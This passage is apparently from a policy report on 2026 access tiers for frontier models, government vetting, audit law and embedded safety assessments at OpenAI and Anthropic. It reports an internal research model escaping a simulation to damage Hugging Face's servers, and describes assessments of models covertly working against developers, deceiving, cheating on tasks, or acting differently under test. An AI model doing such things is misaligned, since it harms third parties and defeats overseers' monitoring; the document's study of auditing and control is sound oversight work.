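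These cases are good evidence that academics find real flaws and that developers sometimes respond quickly. They are weaker evidence that academic scrutiny makes models safer overall, since the repairs were mostly narrow and nobody has measured how many attacks they prevented. None of these discoveries needed a special academic tier, because an ordinary paid account or published weights were enough. Many studies of this kind broke the developers' terms, and protecting such researchers from bans would probably uncover more flaws than providing another 100,000 free seats.

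### Misuse by academics

There is little public evidence that academics have misused their access. The LLaMA leak may be an example, if an approved researcher was behind it. A clearer case of academic misuse involved no special access. In April 2025, the moderators of a debating forum on Reddit revealed that researchers at the University of Zurich had secretly posted more than 1,000 AI-written comments there to test whether the models could change people's minds. Some comments described invented personal experiences, including that of a rape victim. The researchers had falsely told the models that the forum's users had given informed consent.

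An ethics committee had reviewed the study beforehand. The university later issued a formal warning, and the researchers decided not to publish. The harm was far smaller than anything Mythos's safeguards are meant to prevent, but the case is evidence against vetting by affiliation, because the researchers were real academics at a respected university, with a research plan they could have shown to any developer.

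One case is no basis for estimating the rate of misuse among the very many academics who use these models. Developers could easily supply better evidence by publishing how many academic accounts they suspend each year, why, and how many they restore on appeal. These figures would show how often academics abuse their access and how often developers mistake research for abuse.

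## Access for vetted specialists and government-approved users

The free academic programmes mostly offer models that anyone can buy. Specialists who pass a stricter check can get models that refuse fewer requests than the public versions or that aren't on general sale. OpenAI and Anthropic both opened such tiers for security work in the first half of 2026, and in June the US government began approving some of the users.

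### How OpenAI admits security specialists

OpenAI started a pilot on 5 February 2026 alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, its most capable model for cybersecurity at the time. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that filters on hacking requests had hindered honest defenders, so the company decided to consider who was asking as well as what they asked.

OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* lists three ways to get access. Individuals verify their identity on a web page. Companies ask their OpenAI representative for trusted access for an entire team, so the employer largely decides who the users are. Researchers who need an even more permissive model can express interest in an invitation-only programme.

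The usage rules still prohibit approved members from stealing data, making or spreading malware, and running destructive or unauthorised tests. Automated classifiers also continue to monitor for suspicious activity. OpenAI said it wanted very few users to need the programme, since it was still adjusting the filters that apply to everyone else.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows what each access level allowed in May, using a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write working attack code and offered safer help, such as a scanner for vulnerable versions. With trusted access, the same model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on, but would not run the exploit against a live address. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the version for specialists, ran the exploit against a live address, broke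 into the test server and reported the server's system details.

These access levels differed much more in permissions than in ability. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less and did not expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every test. Someone who stole a Cyber account would therefore have gained a model that refused less but was not much more capable. The prompt in OpenAI's example also contains no proof that the user had permission to attack the target. OpenAI relies instead on vetting, monitoring and an agreed scope of use.

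OpenAI at first wanted to look more open than Anthropic. In April its researcher Fouad Matin told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). But OpenAI initially gave that month's more permissive model only to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. Two weeks later it announced that GPT-5.5-Cyber would go to "critical cyber defenders". AI Law Wiki's *News-OpenAI-Cyber-Restrictions-2026* (2026) points out that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had criticised Anthropic for the same approach.

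### The Blue and Red tiers

The programme is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's line of security products. The Stack's *OpenAI rolls out new access levels* describes two tiers OpenAI introduced in August. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware and responding to incidents, while Daybreak Red is for authorised attacks and includes specialised models. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders had been getting high refusal rates.

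OpenAI placed tighter limits on its strongest models. Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that OpenAI delayed its Astra model after it reached critical hacking abilities in testing, and then gave only a limited group of testers its full power. Under OpenAI's rules as of late November, Blue members get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol but not on the newer GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra, which require Red. Organisations already in Red need further approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, the most dangerous specialist model.

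Blue has therefore lost some of its value. A freelance researcher who joined in February faced fewer obstacles on OpenAI's best model for security work, but joining now reduces them only on older models. That may be right for a model as capable as Astra, but it means that passing an identity check benefits researchers less each time OpenAI releases a stronger model.

Individuals can't apply for Red. To join Blue, OpenAI's November rules require them to be adults with a paid plan and to protect the account with a physical security key. This may be a problem for academics, because the required security setting isn't available on accounts that an enterprise manages or whose email domain an organisation has claimed. A lecturer with such an account would have to use a private one or persuade the university to apply.

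OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* explains what happens after approval on its API. If suspicious activity passes a threshold, OpenAI can suspend access while it reviews the case, and users who want access restored within seven days have to contact support. OpenAI can suspend just one person if the organisation's software attaches an identifier to each user. Otherwise it may suspend the whole organisation, so one student's experiment could stop everyone else's work.

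OpenAI warns on the same page that trusted access covers the model but not the tools a customer connects to it. It advises customers to check that they have permission for each proposed action, keep logs and set independent limits on network access. AISI and the developers got some of these precautions wrong in the summer. Some approved customers will have less experience with autonomous models, and it is unlikely that all of them will do better.

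Members may not resell their access or build it into services for outsiders. Participating security vendors have a separate route, which since June has let them use GPT-5.5 with trusted access in the products they sell, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). OpenAI also subsidises Daybreak for some operators of critical infrastructure, non-profits and maintainers of open-source software, who can ask for help through OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits*. Both measures partly answer the complaint that early access goes to large firms that could have afforded other protection.

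### The access that disappeared in August

SentiSense's *OpenAI Pauses Model Training and Revokes Access Amid Growing Cybersecurity Concerns* relays a TechCrunch report on five individual researchers who found in August that they had lost their access. OpenAI told one researcher that the problem was "an issue on our end," though the withdrawals looked like part of a security clampdown because the company had paused some of its model training the same week.

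According to an OpenAI help page, the company corrected a technical problem in its verification process, removed access from the affected Blue accounts, and apologised. Some of those users could reapply, with no guarantee of regaining access. At the time, OpenAI did not allow retries or appeals after a failed verification. By November it was offering some people another attempt, but support staff still could not overrule a decision or explain the checks behind it.

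OpenAI didn't explain the error. It may have approved some accounts without a proper check, which would explain why it removed people and asked them to verify again. In that case, OpenAI was wrong to approve the accounts initially and withdrawing access was sensible. But everyone affected may have been a legitimate researcher. OpenAI has not published how many accounts were involved, so the five people who spoke to TechCrunch are a minimum.

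Either way, the episode shows how little an individual can do when a vetting system makes a mistake. The freelance researcher was in the middle of a project and had only an email with instructions and an application form, while a company would have had an account manager to call.

### Biology admits institutions

OpenAI is stricter about who may use its models with fewer safeguards in biology. Its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* offers general models to vetted organisations, not individuals, for work such as vaccine development, public health and supervised teaching. The research must fit the institution's mission. OpenAI's earlier special access programme for life sciences allowed more detailed answers on subjects with both peaceful and harmful uses but still blocked anything associated with weapons.

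The contract makes the institution responsible for much of the monitoring. It addresses channels for reporting misconduct, regular reviews of who has access, and background checks where appropriate. A named person must oversee use of the programme, and the institution must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse or a break-in. The institution must also cover OpenAI's costs if someone else makes a claim over use that broke the terms. Government bodies are exempt from this duty where the law forbids them to accept it, which may help some public universities.

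Refusing access to individuals probably blocks less legitimate work in biology than in cybersecurity. A freelancer can find serious software flaws on a laptop, but hardly anyone does legitimate work with dangerous pathogens outside an institution that already has safety officers. Mistakes in biology are also harder to undo, because a pathogen can't be patched the way software can.

In April, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a separate model for life scientists, to selected customers. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) names the drug companies Amgen and Moderna among the first. It also reports that more than 100 scientists had called for tighter controls on the sensitive biological data that developers use for training. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind* lists three requirements for access: legitimate research with a clear public benefit, controls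 against abuse, and a secure environment that only approved users can enter.

At launch, GPT-Rosalind was open only to enterprise customers in the United States. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, US university laboratories can now apply through a separate academic plan, but it doesn't include API access. This makes the plan more useful for planning an experiment than for studying the model. GPT-Rosalind has two tiers, Research and Discovery, with different models and safeguards, and OpenAI decides which one an applicant qualifies for.

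In May OpenAI added a biodefence programme with one track for outside developers and another for governments. *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the early partners include Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which is using the model to design and assess medical treatments, and the vaccine coalition CEPI, which is applying it to an Ebola strain with no licensed vaccine. OpenAI pays for the developers' access. The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model* reports that academic and non-profit teams can also apply if their project has a clear public benefit.

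| OpenAI programme | Who qualifies | What they get | Monitoring and loss of access | Academics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue | Verified individuals, organisations, governments | Fewer refusals on some general models | Automated checks and temporary suspension; individuals also lose access if they remove their security key | Can apply individually |
| Daybreak Red | Approved business and enterprise organisations | Fewer refusals on the newest models, plus specialised cyber models | Automated checks and temporary suspension | Can't apply individually |
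| Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organisations with a suitable research purpose | General models for approved biology work | Institution oversees use and reports incidents; OpenAI can end access at its sole discretion | Only through an institution |
| GPT-Rosalind | Institutions with controls against misuse | Specialised life-science model | Institution restricts use to approved people in a secure environment | US university laboratories, or teams in the biodefence programme |

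Daybreak approval doesn't include "zero data retention", under which OpenAI doesn't keep a customer's prompts and answers. Organisations have to get that separately, and those that do face additional automatic blocks on individual requests. This is reasonable, because a developer that keeps no records has to stop misuse as it happens.

It is unclear whether a university counts as a business or enterprise organisation for Daybreak Red. If it doesn't, academics who study how models carry out attacks can't use the tier they most need.

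### Mythos since April

Anthropic began with a much smaller group, announcing on 7 April that only a handpicked set of technology and security companies could use Mythos Preview. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it was the first AI company to restrict a new model in this way. Access to Mythos then changed several times, not always by Anthropic's choice.

| 2026 | Event | Who could use Mythos |
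|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | Handpicked companies |
| Mid-June | US directive bars foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No customers, because Anthropic withdrew both models |
| 26 June | Government lifts its restrictions on Mythos 5 | A small group of security specialists and infrastructure providers |
| 1 July | Press reports the return of both models | Approved users |
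| August | Anthropic builds Mythos 5 into Claude Security | Also customers of that product, indirectly |
| October | Anthropic divides its verification programme into three tiers | Approved organisations, and individuals in the lowest tier |
| November | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.2 | Members of the same three tiers |

For a few days at the end of June, Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, was back in use while the public still couldn't get Fable, the safer one. This can make sense because a jailbreak for Fable would have worked for anyone with an account, whereas Mythos went only to a small number of known organisations.

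The argument depends on whether the jailbreak was serious enough to justify a ban. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, thought it wasn't. According to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), he told reporters that almost nobody in the industry saw "any factual basis for this action". He had read an analysis of research on Fable by Amazon, which is Anthropic's main cloud provider and so has a stake in its sales. Stamos works for a company that sells AI security. His view still carries weight, because outside experts can judge the evidence on jailbreaks if they are allowed to see it.

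### Government approval

In May, President Trump postponed an executive order on reviewing the most powerful models, hours before he was due to sign it, as Buntz recounts. In June he signed one that set up a voluntary framework, under which developers can let federal officials examine a model's national security risks for up to 30 days before its public release.

Officials used the idea on 26 June, before they had worked out the details. At the administration's request, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 government-approved customers. OpenAI said that Sol did not cross its own risk threshold and was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks. The company accepted the restriction as a temporary step, but BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) quotes it as opposing such a process as "the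 long-term default".

OpenAI could presumably have refused legally, but two weeks earlier the same government had issued a directive that led a competitor to take its two best models off the market, so calling OpenAI's cooperation "voluntary" probably didn't mean much. By mid-July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) described a shift of power from the companies to the government.

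After a meeting with technology companies in early August, details emerged of a White House AI vetting plan that would exempt lower-cost open models, according to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. Tucker (2026), in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, reported that much of the process remained confidential. The White House finished the framework in August but had still not released it in September, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported.

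The exemption fits awkwardly with the security argument, because nobody can withdraw an open model if a review comes too late. Still, cheaper models are probably weaker on the whole, and reviewing all of them would take a lot of staff.

In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described the government's "trusted partner" programme as possibly one of the most sought-after in corporate America. Members can use the most advanced models before the public does, but companies outside it that wanted early access were confused about how membership worked.

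### The effect on international research groups

A typical university laboratory includes people from several countries, and the June directive restricted access by nationality rather than location. Suppose an American professor at a university in California works with a German doctoral student and an Indian postdoctoral researcher. Under the directive, the professor could have kept using Fable 5, but the other two could not, even in the same laboratory. In practice, all three lost access because Anthropic switched the model off for everyone.

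The directive lasted only a few weeks for most users, and a group that kept to older models would hardly have noticed. It does more damage as a precedent, because a research group planning a two-year project around one model now has to consider that some members could lose access overnight because of their nationality. Groups that recruit mainly from abroad have the most reason to choose a model whose weights they can download.

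Some access is still restricted by location. The academic plan for GPT-Rosalind covers laboratories at US universities, so a European partner in a joint project can't apply through it. Daybreak isn't available in every region either. A foreign laboratory may therefore be unable to repeat an American result, even if it follows the same published method.

In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until the US had reviewed them, Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. It wanted to ensure that American systems were secure before partners received the models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). If release dates stay the same, each day of US review leaves the British testers one day less to test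 a model before its release.

### Security and favouritism

There is a serious case for a government list of approved users. Officials may know about threats that a company doesn't, such as which foreign groups are likely to target a power grid. They can also judge which organisations most need time to prepare, while a developer has a commercial reason to put its best customers first. It is also much easier to monitor 20 known organisations than a million subscribers.

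That supports a short delay for the most capable models, but not a secret list. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman who has co-written a bipartisan bill on AI, complained that the administration was deciding "company by company" who got the newest model, with no law, process or oversight. This is a problem even without proof of favouritism, because a security firm left off the list can't tell whether it failed a check, applied too late or annoyed someone in the White House. Its competitor may already be selling a product built on the new model.

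Some in the industry seem to have come to a similar view. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) found that the new vetting made some technology companies long for the kind of regulation they had under President Biden. They had backed Trump expecting light regulation. Published criteria would be more predictable, even if they were stricter, and the government could publish them without naming the members or revealing any weakness in their systems.

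Tight limits can also push specialists toward models whose use neither the developer nor the government can see. Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026) reported in July that some security researchers were leaving locked American models for open ones, including Chinese models, that they could run on their own machines. It is hard to know how many have switched. Each one who leaves removes an honest user from the developer's records, which never included the criminals who use the same open models.

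### What anyone has measured

The best outside evidence on results is still Mosk's study of Project Glasswing, which found that companies disclosed more flaws but attackers exploited no fewer. The study was possible because flaws become public when companies disclose them. No comparable study exists for Trusted Access for Cyber. In its May announcement, OpenAI quoted praise from Cisco, Intel and other partners and said early users of GPT-5.5-Cyber had confirmed serious vulnerabilities. It did not say how many, but promised a technical account later.

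There is even less information on misuse. OpenAI explains what can trigger a suspension and expects its checks to affect only a small portion of traffic, but its rules don't include how many members it has suspended or how many of those were innocent. Only OpenAI can compare the rate of suspicious activity among vetted users with the rate among everyone else. That comparison would be the most direct test of whether vetting selects safer people, although it would have to treat the attacks vetted users are allowed to run separately.

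The government's list is harder still to assess. To show that the hold on GPT-5.6 Sol was worthwhile, officials would need to identify flaws that the 20 or so customers fixed before the wider release and that attackers would otherwise have used. The companies and the government may have records of such fixes. Until they release some, the claim that the delay protected anyone rests on the general argument for giving defenders a head start.

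Outsiders could estimate how often vetting fails without the developers' records. Testers could apply for trusted access with a forged document or an invented research project, much as regulators sometimes send teenagers into shops to see whether the staff will sell them alcohol. A few dozen attempts would give a rough estimate. But OpenAI's biology terms treat false information as a serious breach of contract, so testers would need the company's permission first, and the staff who review applications could not be told about the test.

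## What audit rules require and what auditors have been given

Outsiders need a developer's permission to test its vetting, and auditors need the same permission to read a model's training records. The European Commission can now demand access for its own experts, but private auditors depend on a contract that the developer is free to refuse.

### What the EU asks for

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and try to break their safeguards, but it lets them do this in-house. The voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, goes further. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused.

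Signatories to the Code promise to have qualified independent evaluators test each model, in addition to running their own tests. They can skip the independent tests if the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they looked early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, and found none. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when they judge the risk.

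Under the Code, evaluators should get "appropriate" access, which depends on the risk and the test. The Code mentions activations, gradients and versions with few safeguards, but the developer first judges whether a test needs them. A developer could offer only black-box access and call it appropriate. The Commission could best respond by citing the experiments in which further training brought back knowledge that prompts had failed to reveal.

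The Code gives outsiders more access after a model is released. Signatories promise an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow some basic rules, and normally may not delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 working days.

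None of this gives evaluators a veto. A signatory sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and decides whether the model meets them.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require access to the model's API or source code. These evaluations are for cases where the documents are insufficient or the Commission suspects a systemic risk, so they resemble investigations more than routine audits. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

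### Does the law cover testing before release?

Lawyers disagree about whether the Commission can use these powers over the summer's break-ins. Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development that takes place before a model goes on the market. Developers can argue that this exactly describes OpenAI running a benchmark on a research model it never meant to sell.

The same article withholds the exemption from "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. An agent that gets out of a simulation by accident and reaches another company's servers doesn't fit that definition well, even though the servers are real.

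The developers' argument seems stronger for OpenAI's research model than for Mythos 5, which was already on sale when the UK's AISI tested it. If the exemption covers the research model, the Act is weakest for the most dangerous tests. Developers would also have a reason to delay releasing their riskiest models, which may be good for the public but would leave outsiders with less to inspect.

### California, New York and the White House

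Since January 2026, California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has required large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk that explains how they use outside assessors. When they release a new model, they must report how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer could meet this reporting requirement by stating that it involved none. An earlier draft of the bill would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed the audit requirement before passing the bill.

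OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the California law, and designed it to meet the EU Code as well. Using one document saves work, and may also mean that the stricter of the two sets of rules influences what Californians can read.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Its amended text closely follows California's law but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and creates a state office to oversee developers. Neither law requires an independent audit.

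The White House Accord of 2026 is voluntary. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes that OpenAI presents its recent outside assessments as fulfilling its commitments under the Accord, and notes that nobody was forcing the company to do anything. Government testing in the US also depends on consent, and the executive order of June 2026 did not change that. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's arrangements with American and British testers as voluntary agreements.

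| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Is an outside audit mandatory? | Must a model pass before wider release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Enforceable since August | No, but the Commission can evaluate a model | No, but the Commission can restrict a model |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Signatories promise independent evaluation, with exceptions | No, the developer judges the risk |
| California's SB 53 | In force | No, only disclosure | No |
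| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect in January 2027 | No, only disclosure | No |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | No | Apparently not |

### Four levels of assurance

An "audit" can mean that someone tested a chatbot for a week or that a team searched the company's records for months. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to distinguish such cases. An AAL describes how far a reader can rely on the auditor's conclusion, whereas Charnock and colleagues' access levels describe what a tester gets to see. At the lowest AAL, the auditor depends heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the highest, the auditor can rule out significant deception by the company.

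Suppose a developer claims to monitor all internal use of a model. At AAL-1, an auditor might read the company's description of the monitor and test it on examples the company supplies. At AAL-2, the auditor would need more of the company's non-public records and would probably interview the staff who run the monitor. At AAL-3, the auditor might choose which logs to inspect and check them against records of computing use. At AAL-4, the auditor would have to establish that no unmonitored copy was running anywhere, even if managers were trying to hide one.

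Brundage and colleagues regard AAL-1 as the best of existing practice in January 2026 and recommend it as a minimum for frontier AI, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The top two levels aren't yet technically or organisationally feasible.

They also want each finding to include the conditions under which it holds, and to expire when those conditions change. For example, a June audit of Fable 5's biology filters would have been out of date by August, when Anthropic loosened them.

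Some of the paper's many authors work for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and other organisations that would get more work if companies took its advice, which is a reason to discount its support for audits a little. But the paper also proposes an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the body that oversees the accountants of American listed companies. Auditors looking for easy money would be unlikely to propose such oversight.

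### What the contracts used to say

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from the company's contracts with outside testers. Testers could use their work in academic publications only if OpenAI first approved the text in writing. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and accuracy. Confidential information included the testers' own work, the terms of the contract and everything an unreleased model produced. On a strict reading, testers who had been refused something important needed OpenAI's consent to tell readers about it.

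The extracts also contain an exception that allowed researchers to publish non-commercial research without approval if the results came from a version of the model that was open to the public. Most other information, apart from trade secrets, stopped being confidential after two years.

OpenAI offered to pay all of its assessors, in money or free use of its models, though some declined. It stated that no payment depended on the results, but payment can still influence an auditor who hopes to be hired again.

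### The promise of "employee-like" access

In September 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic pledged to host independent evaluators and give them an employee's access. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised "employee-like access" on 12 September. Ten days later, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI had published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. One principle was that the company should have time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it.

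On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They were Apollo Research, METR, the non-profit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, which sells tools for looking inside models.

| Assessor | Question | Main access | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Do models covertly work against their developer, and would OpenAI notice? | Selected models, training versions and data, monitoring records, approved staff | Two reports, after redaction |
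| Transluce | How well do OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks? | A few models, unedited chains of thought, selected tests, many transcripts | One report on released models, after redaction |
| METR | How did a model misbehave during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run? | Versions from that run, transcripts, monitoring records | Findings, after redaction |
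| Goodfire | What do the model's internals reveal about problems in training? | Model internals | Findings as the work progresses, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for successful results. METR has also reached a preliminary agreement to test OpenAI's monitors.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but cannot ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions.

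Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer says that a monitor was switched off for a week, for example, Apollo could check the logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm the claim, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined. The rule protects OpenAI from having office gossip published, but it makes employees much less useful as sources on anything the company failed to record.

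Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of a six-week pilot that begins in early December. OpenAI pays for the computing but not for Transluce's work. It approves the people Transluce sends and decides on any request for further access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It can take disagreements to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted findings.

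Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. This restriction is the most serious one, because an internal research model did most of the damage at Hugging Face. If Transluce found that a similar model was deceptive, the public wouldn't learn about it, although the board committee would.

Goodfire's independence is harder to judge. Mowshowitz thinks its assessment looks a lot like contract work, and relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. A team whose findings go mainly to the developer's own researchers is closer to a consultant than an auditor, though Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer.

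### Critics, and why the assessors accepted

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) collected the main objections. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal chat. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they can talk substantively.

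Tomek Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to drop quietly. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI had fired him and two other safety employees by the time he said this, so he has both first-hand knowledge and a grievance. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

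The critics are right about the promise. Transluce itself states that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access.

The restrictions on conversation could also hide the kind of fault that outsiders need to find. OpenAI's leaders missed the significance of the early signs of the Hugging Face attack. An assessor who could read the internal chat might have understood them, but one limited to a list of approved contacts would have had that chance only if the list happened to include the right people.

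Apollo had explained in September why it wanted to work inside a developer. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the most severe risks may come from models that a company uses internally long before release. Other risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, which prompting the model cannot reveal. A model may also behave differently when it can tell it is being tested.

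On this reasoning, limited access during training can be more valuable than generous access to the final product. Transluce calls its pilot a first step and plans a more complete assessment in early 2027. Apollo's agreement gives it the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, a term Apollo treats as essential.

Accepting weak terms is risky because the developer can tell customers and legislators that four respected organisations are auditing it. Apollo had warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded assessments "may not amount to much" if assessors lacked access or resources, or if their findings carried little weight. The right to complain is the main protection against this, and Apollo used it within three weeks. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that OpenAI was treating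 the assignment as "one part of one model's training", according to Apollo's head of research. Apollo said this was too narrow for a credible embedded assessment, and the Nightingale researchers thought the assignment might never reach a definite answer.

Under the strict reading of the 2025 contracts, the public would not have learned any of this. Its disclosure is progress in openness about audits, even if the audit itself proves disappointing.

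### What METR could say about Anthropic

METR worked inside Anthropic to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, and published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the assessment took eleven weeks, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and included about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic provided free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

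METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main published evidence is an index of benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

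Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information. METR disclosed that Anthropic used this right on a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, which readers therefore can't check. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers go faster. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

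Anthropic's reason is serious, because a report meant to warn people that AI development is speeding up would be self-defeating if it taught competitors how to speed up. But the same reason could justify withholding nearly anything a reader would want in order to disagree with METR, and Anthropic decided what it applied to.

The assessment also produced a finding that no outsider could have reached alone. Anthropic's public risk report in August described a significant speed-up from AI that had not yet reached a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version, which METR was allowed to read, was less certain. Its central estimate was a speed-up of just under two times. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the company's own indicators.

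The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial as a measurement, but it mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-driven acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had seen from current ones. The timing suggests that the review had some influence, though Anthropic may have been about to say so anyway.

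Anthropic compares fairly well with OpenAI. METR saw scores for unreleased models and talked to the researchers who could explain them, which Brinsa reports exceeded METR's expectations. But Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models. METR had only information about the models, which suited a question about the speed of research but would not have been enough to find out whether one of them was deceptive.

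In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) says he would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the report at all. He wants the US Congress to subpoena the full version. This division of work is sensible because an auditor who has promised confidentiality can tell legislators that important evidence exists, and legislators have powers to obtain it that the auditor lacks.

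### An audit as a condition for wider access

A developer could require an auditor's approval each time it gives a new group access to a model, such as when it moves from staff to a few specialists or from specialists to the public. None of the laws above requires this. The nearest example in OpenAI's account of its testing concerns gpt-oss, a model whose weights it planned to publish. Before release, OpenAI trained the model to be as dangerous as possible, to see what a criminal might achieve with it, and asked outside assessors to review the method. OpenAI changed the experiment to follow some of their recommendations and explained why it rejected others. The assessors influenced the decision but could not have stopped the release.

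In the invented calculation earlier, an audit prevented more harm than it caused once the model had more than 150,000 users. If real audits are at all similar, the best time for a compulsory audit is just before public release. Requiring a deep audit before 25 specialists can start work would add risk and delay for little benefit.

A condition of this kind needs a clear question. Apollo's principles call for developers to state specific safety claims that assessors can verify or falsify. Its pilot follows that pattern and will examine, among other claims, whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any attempt at subversion. If Apollo falsified that claim, OpenAI would have a definite reason not to give the model to more of its staff.

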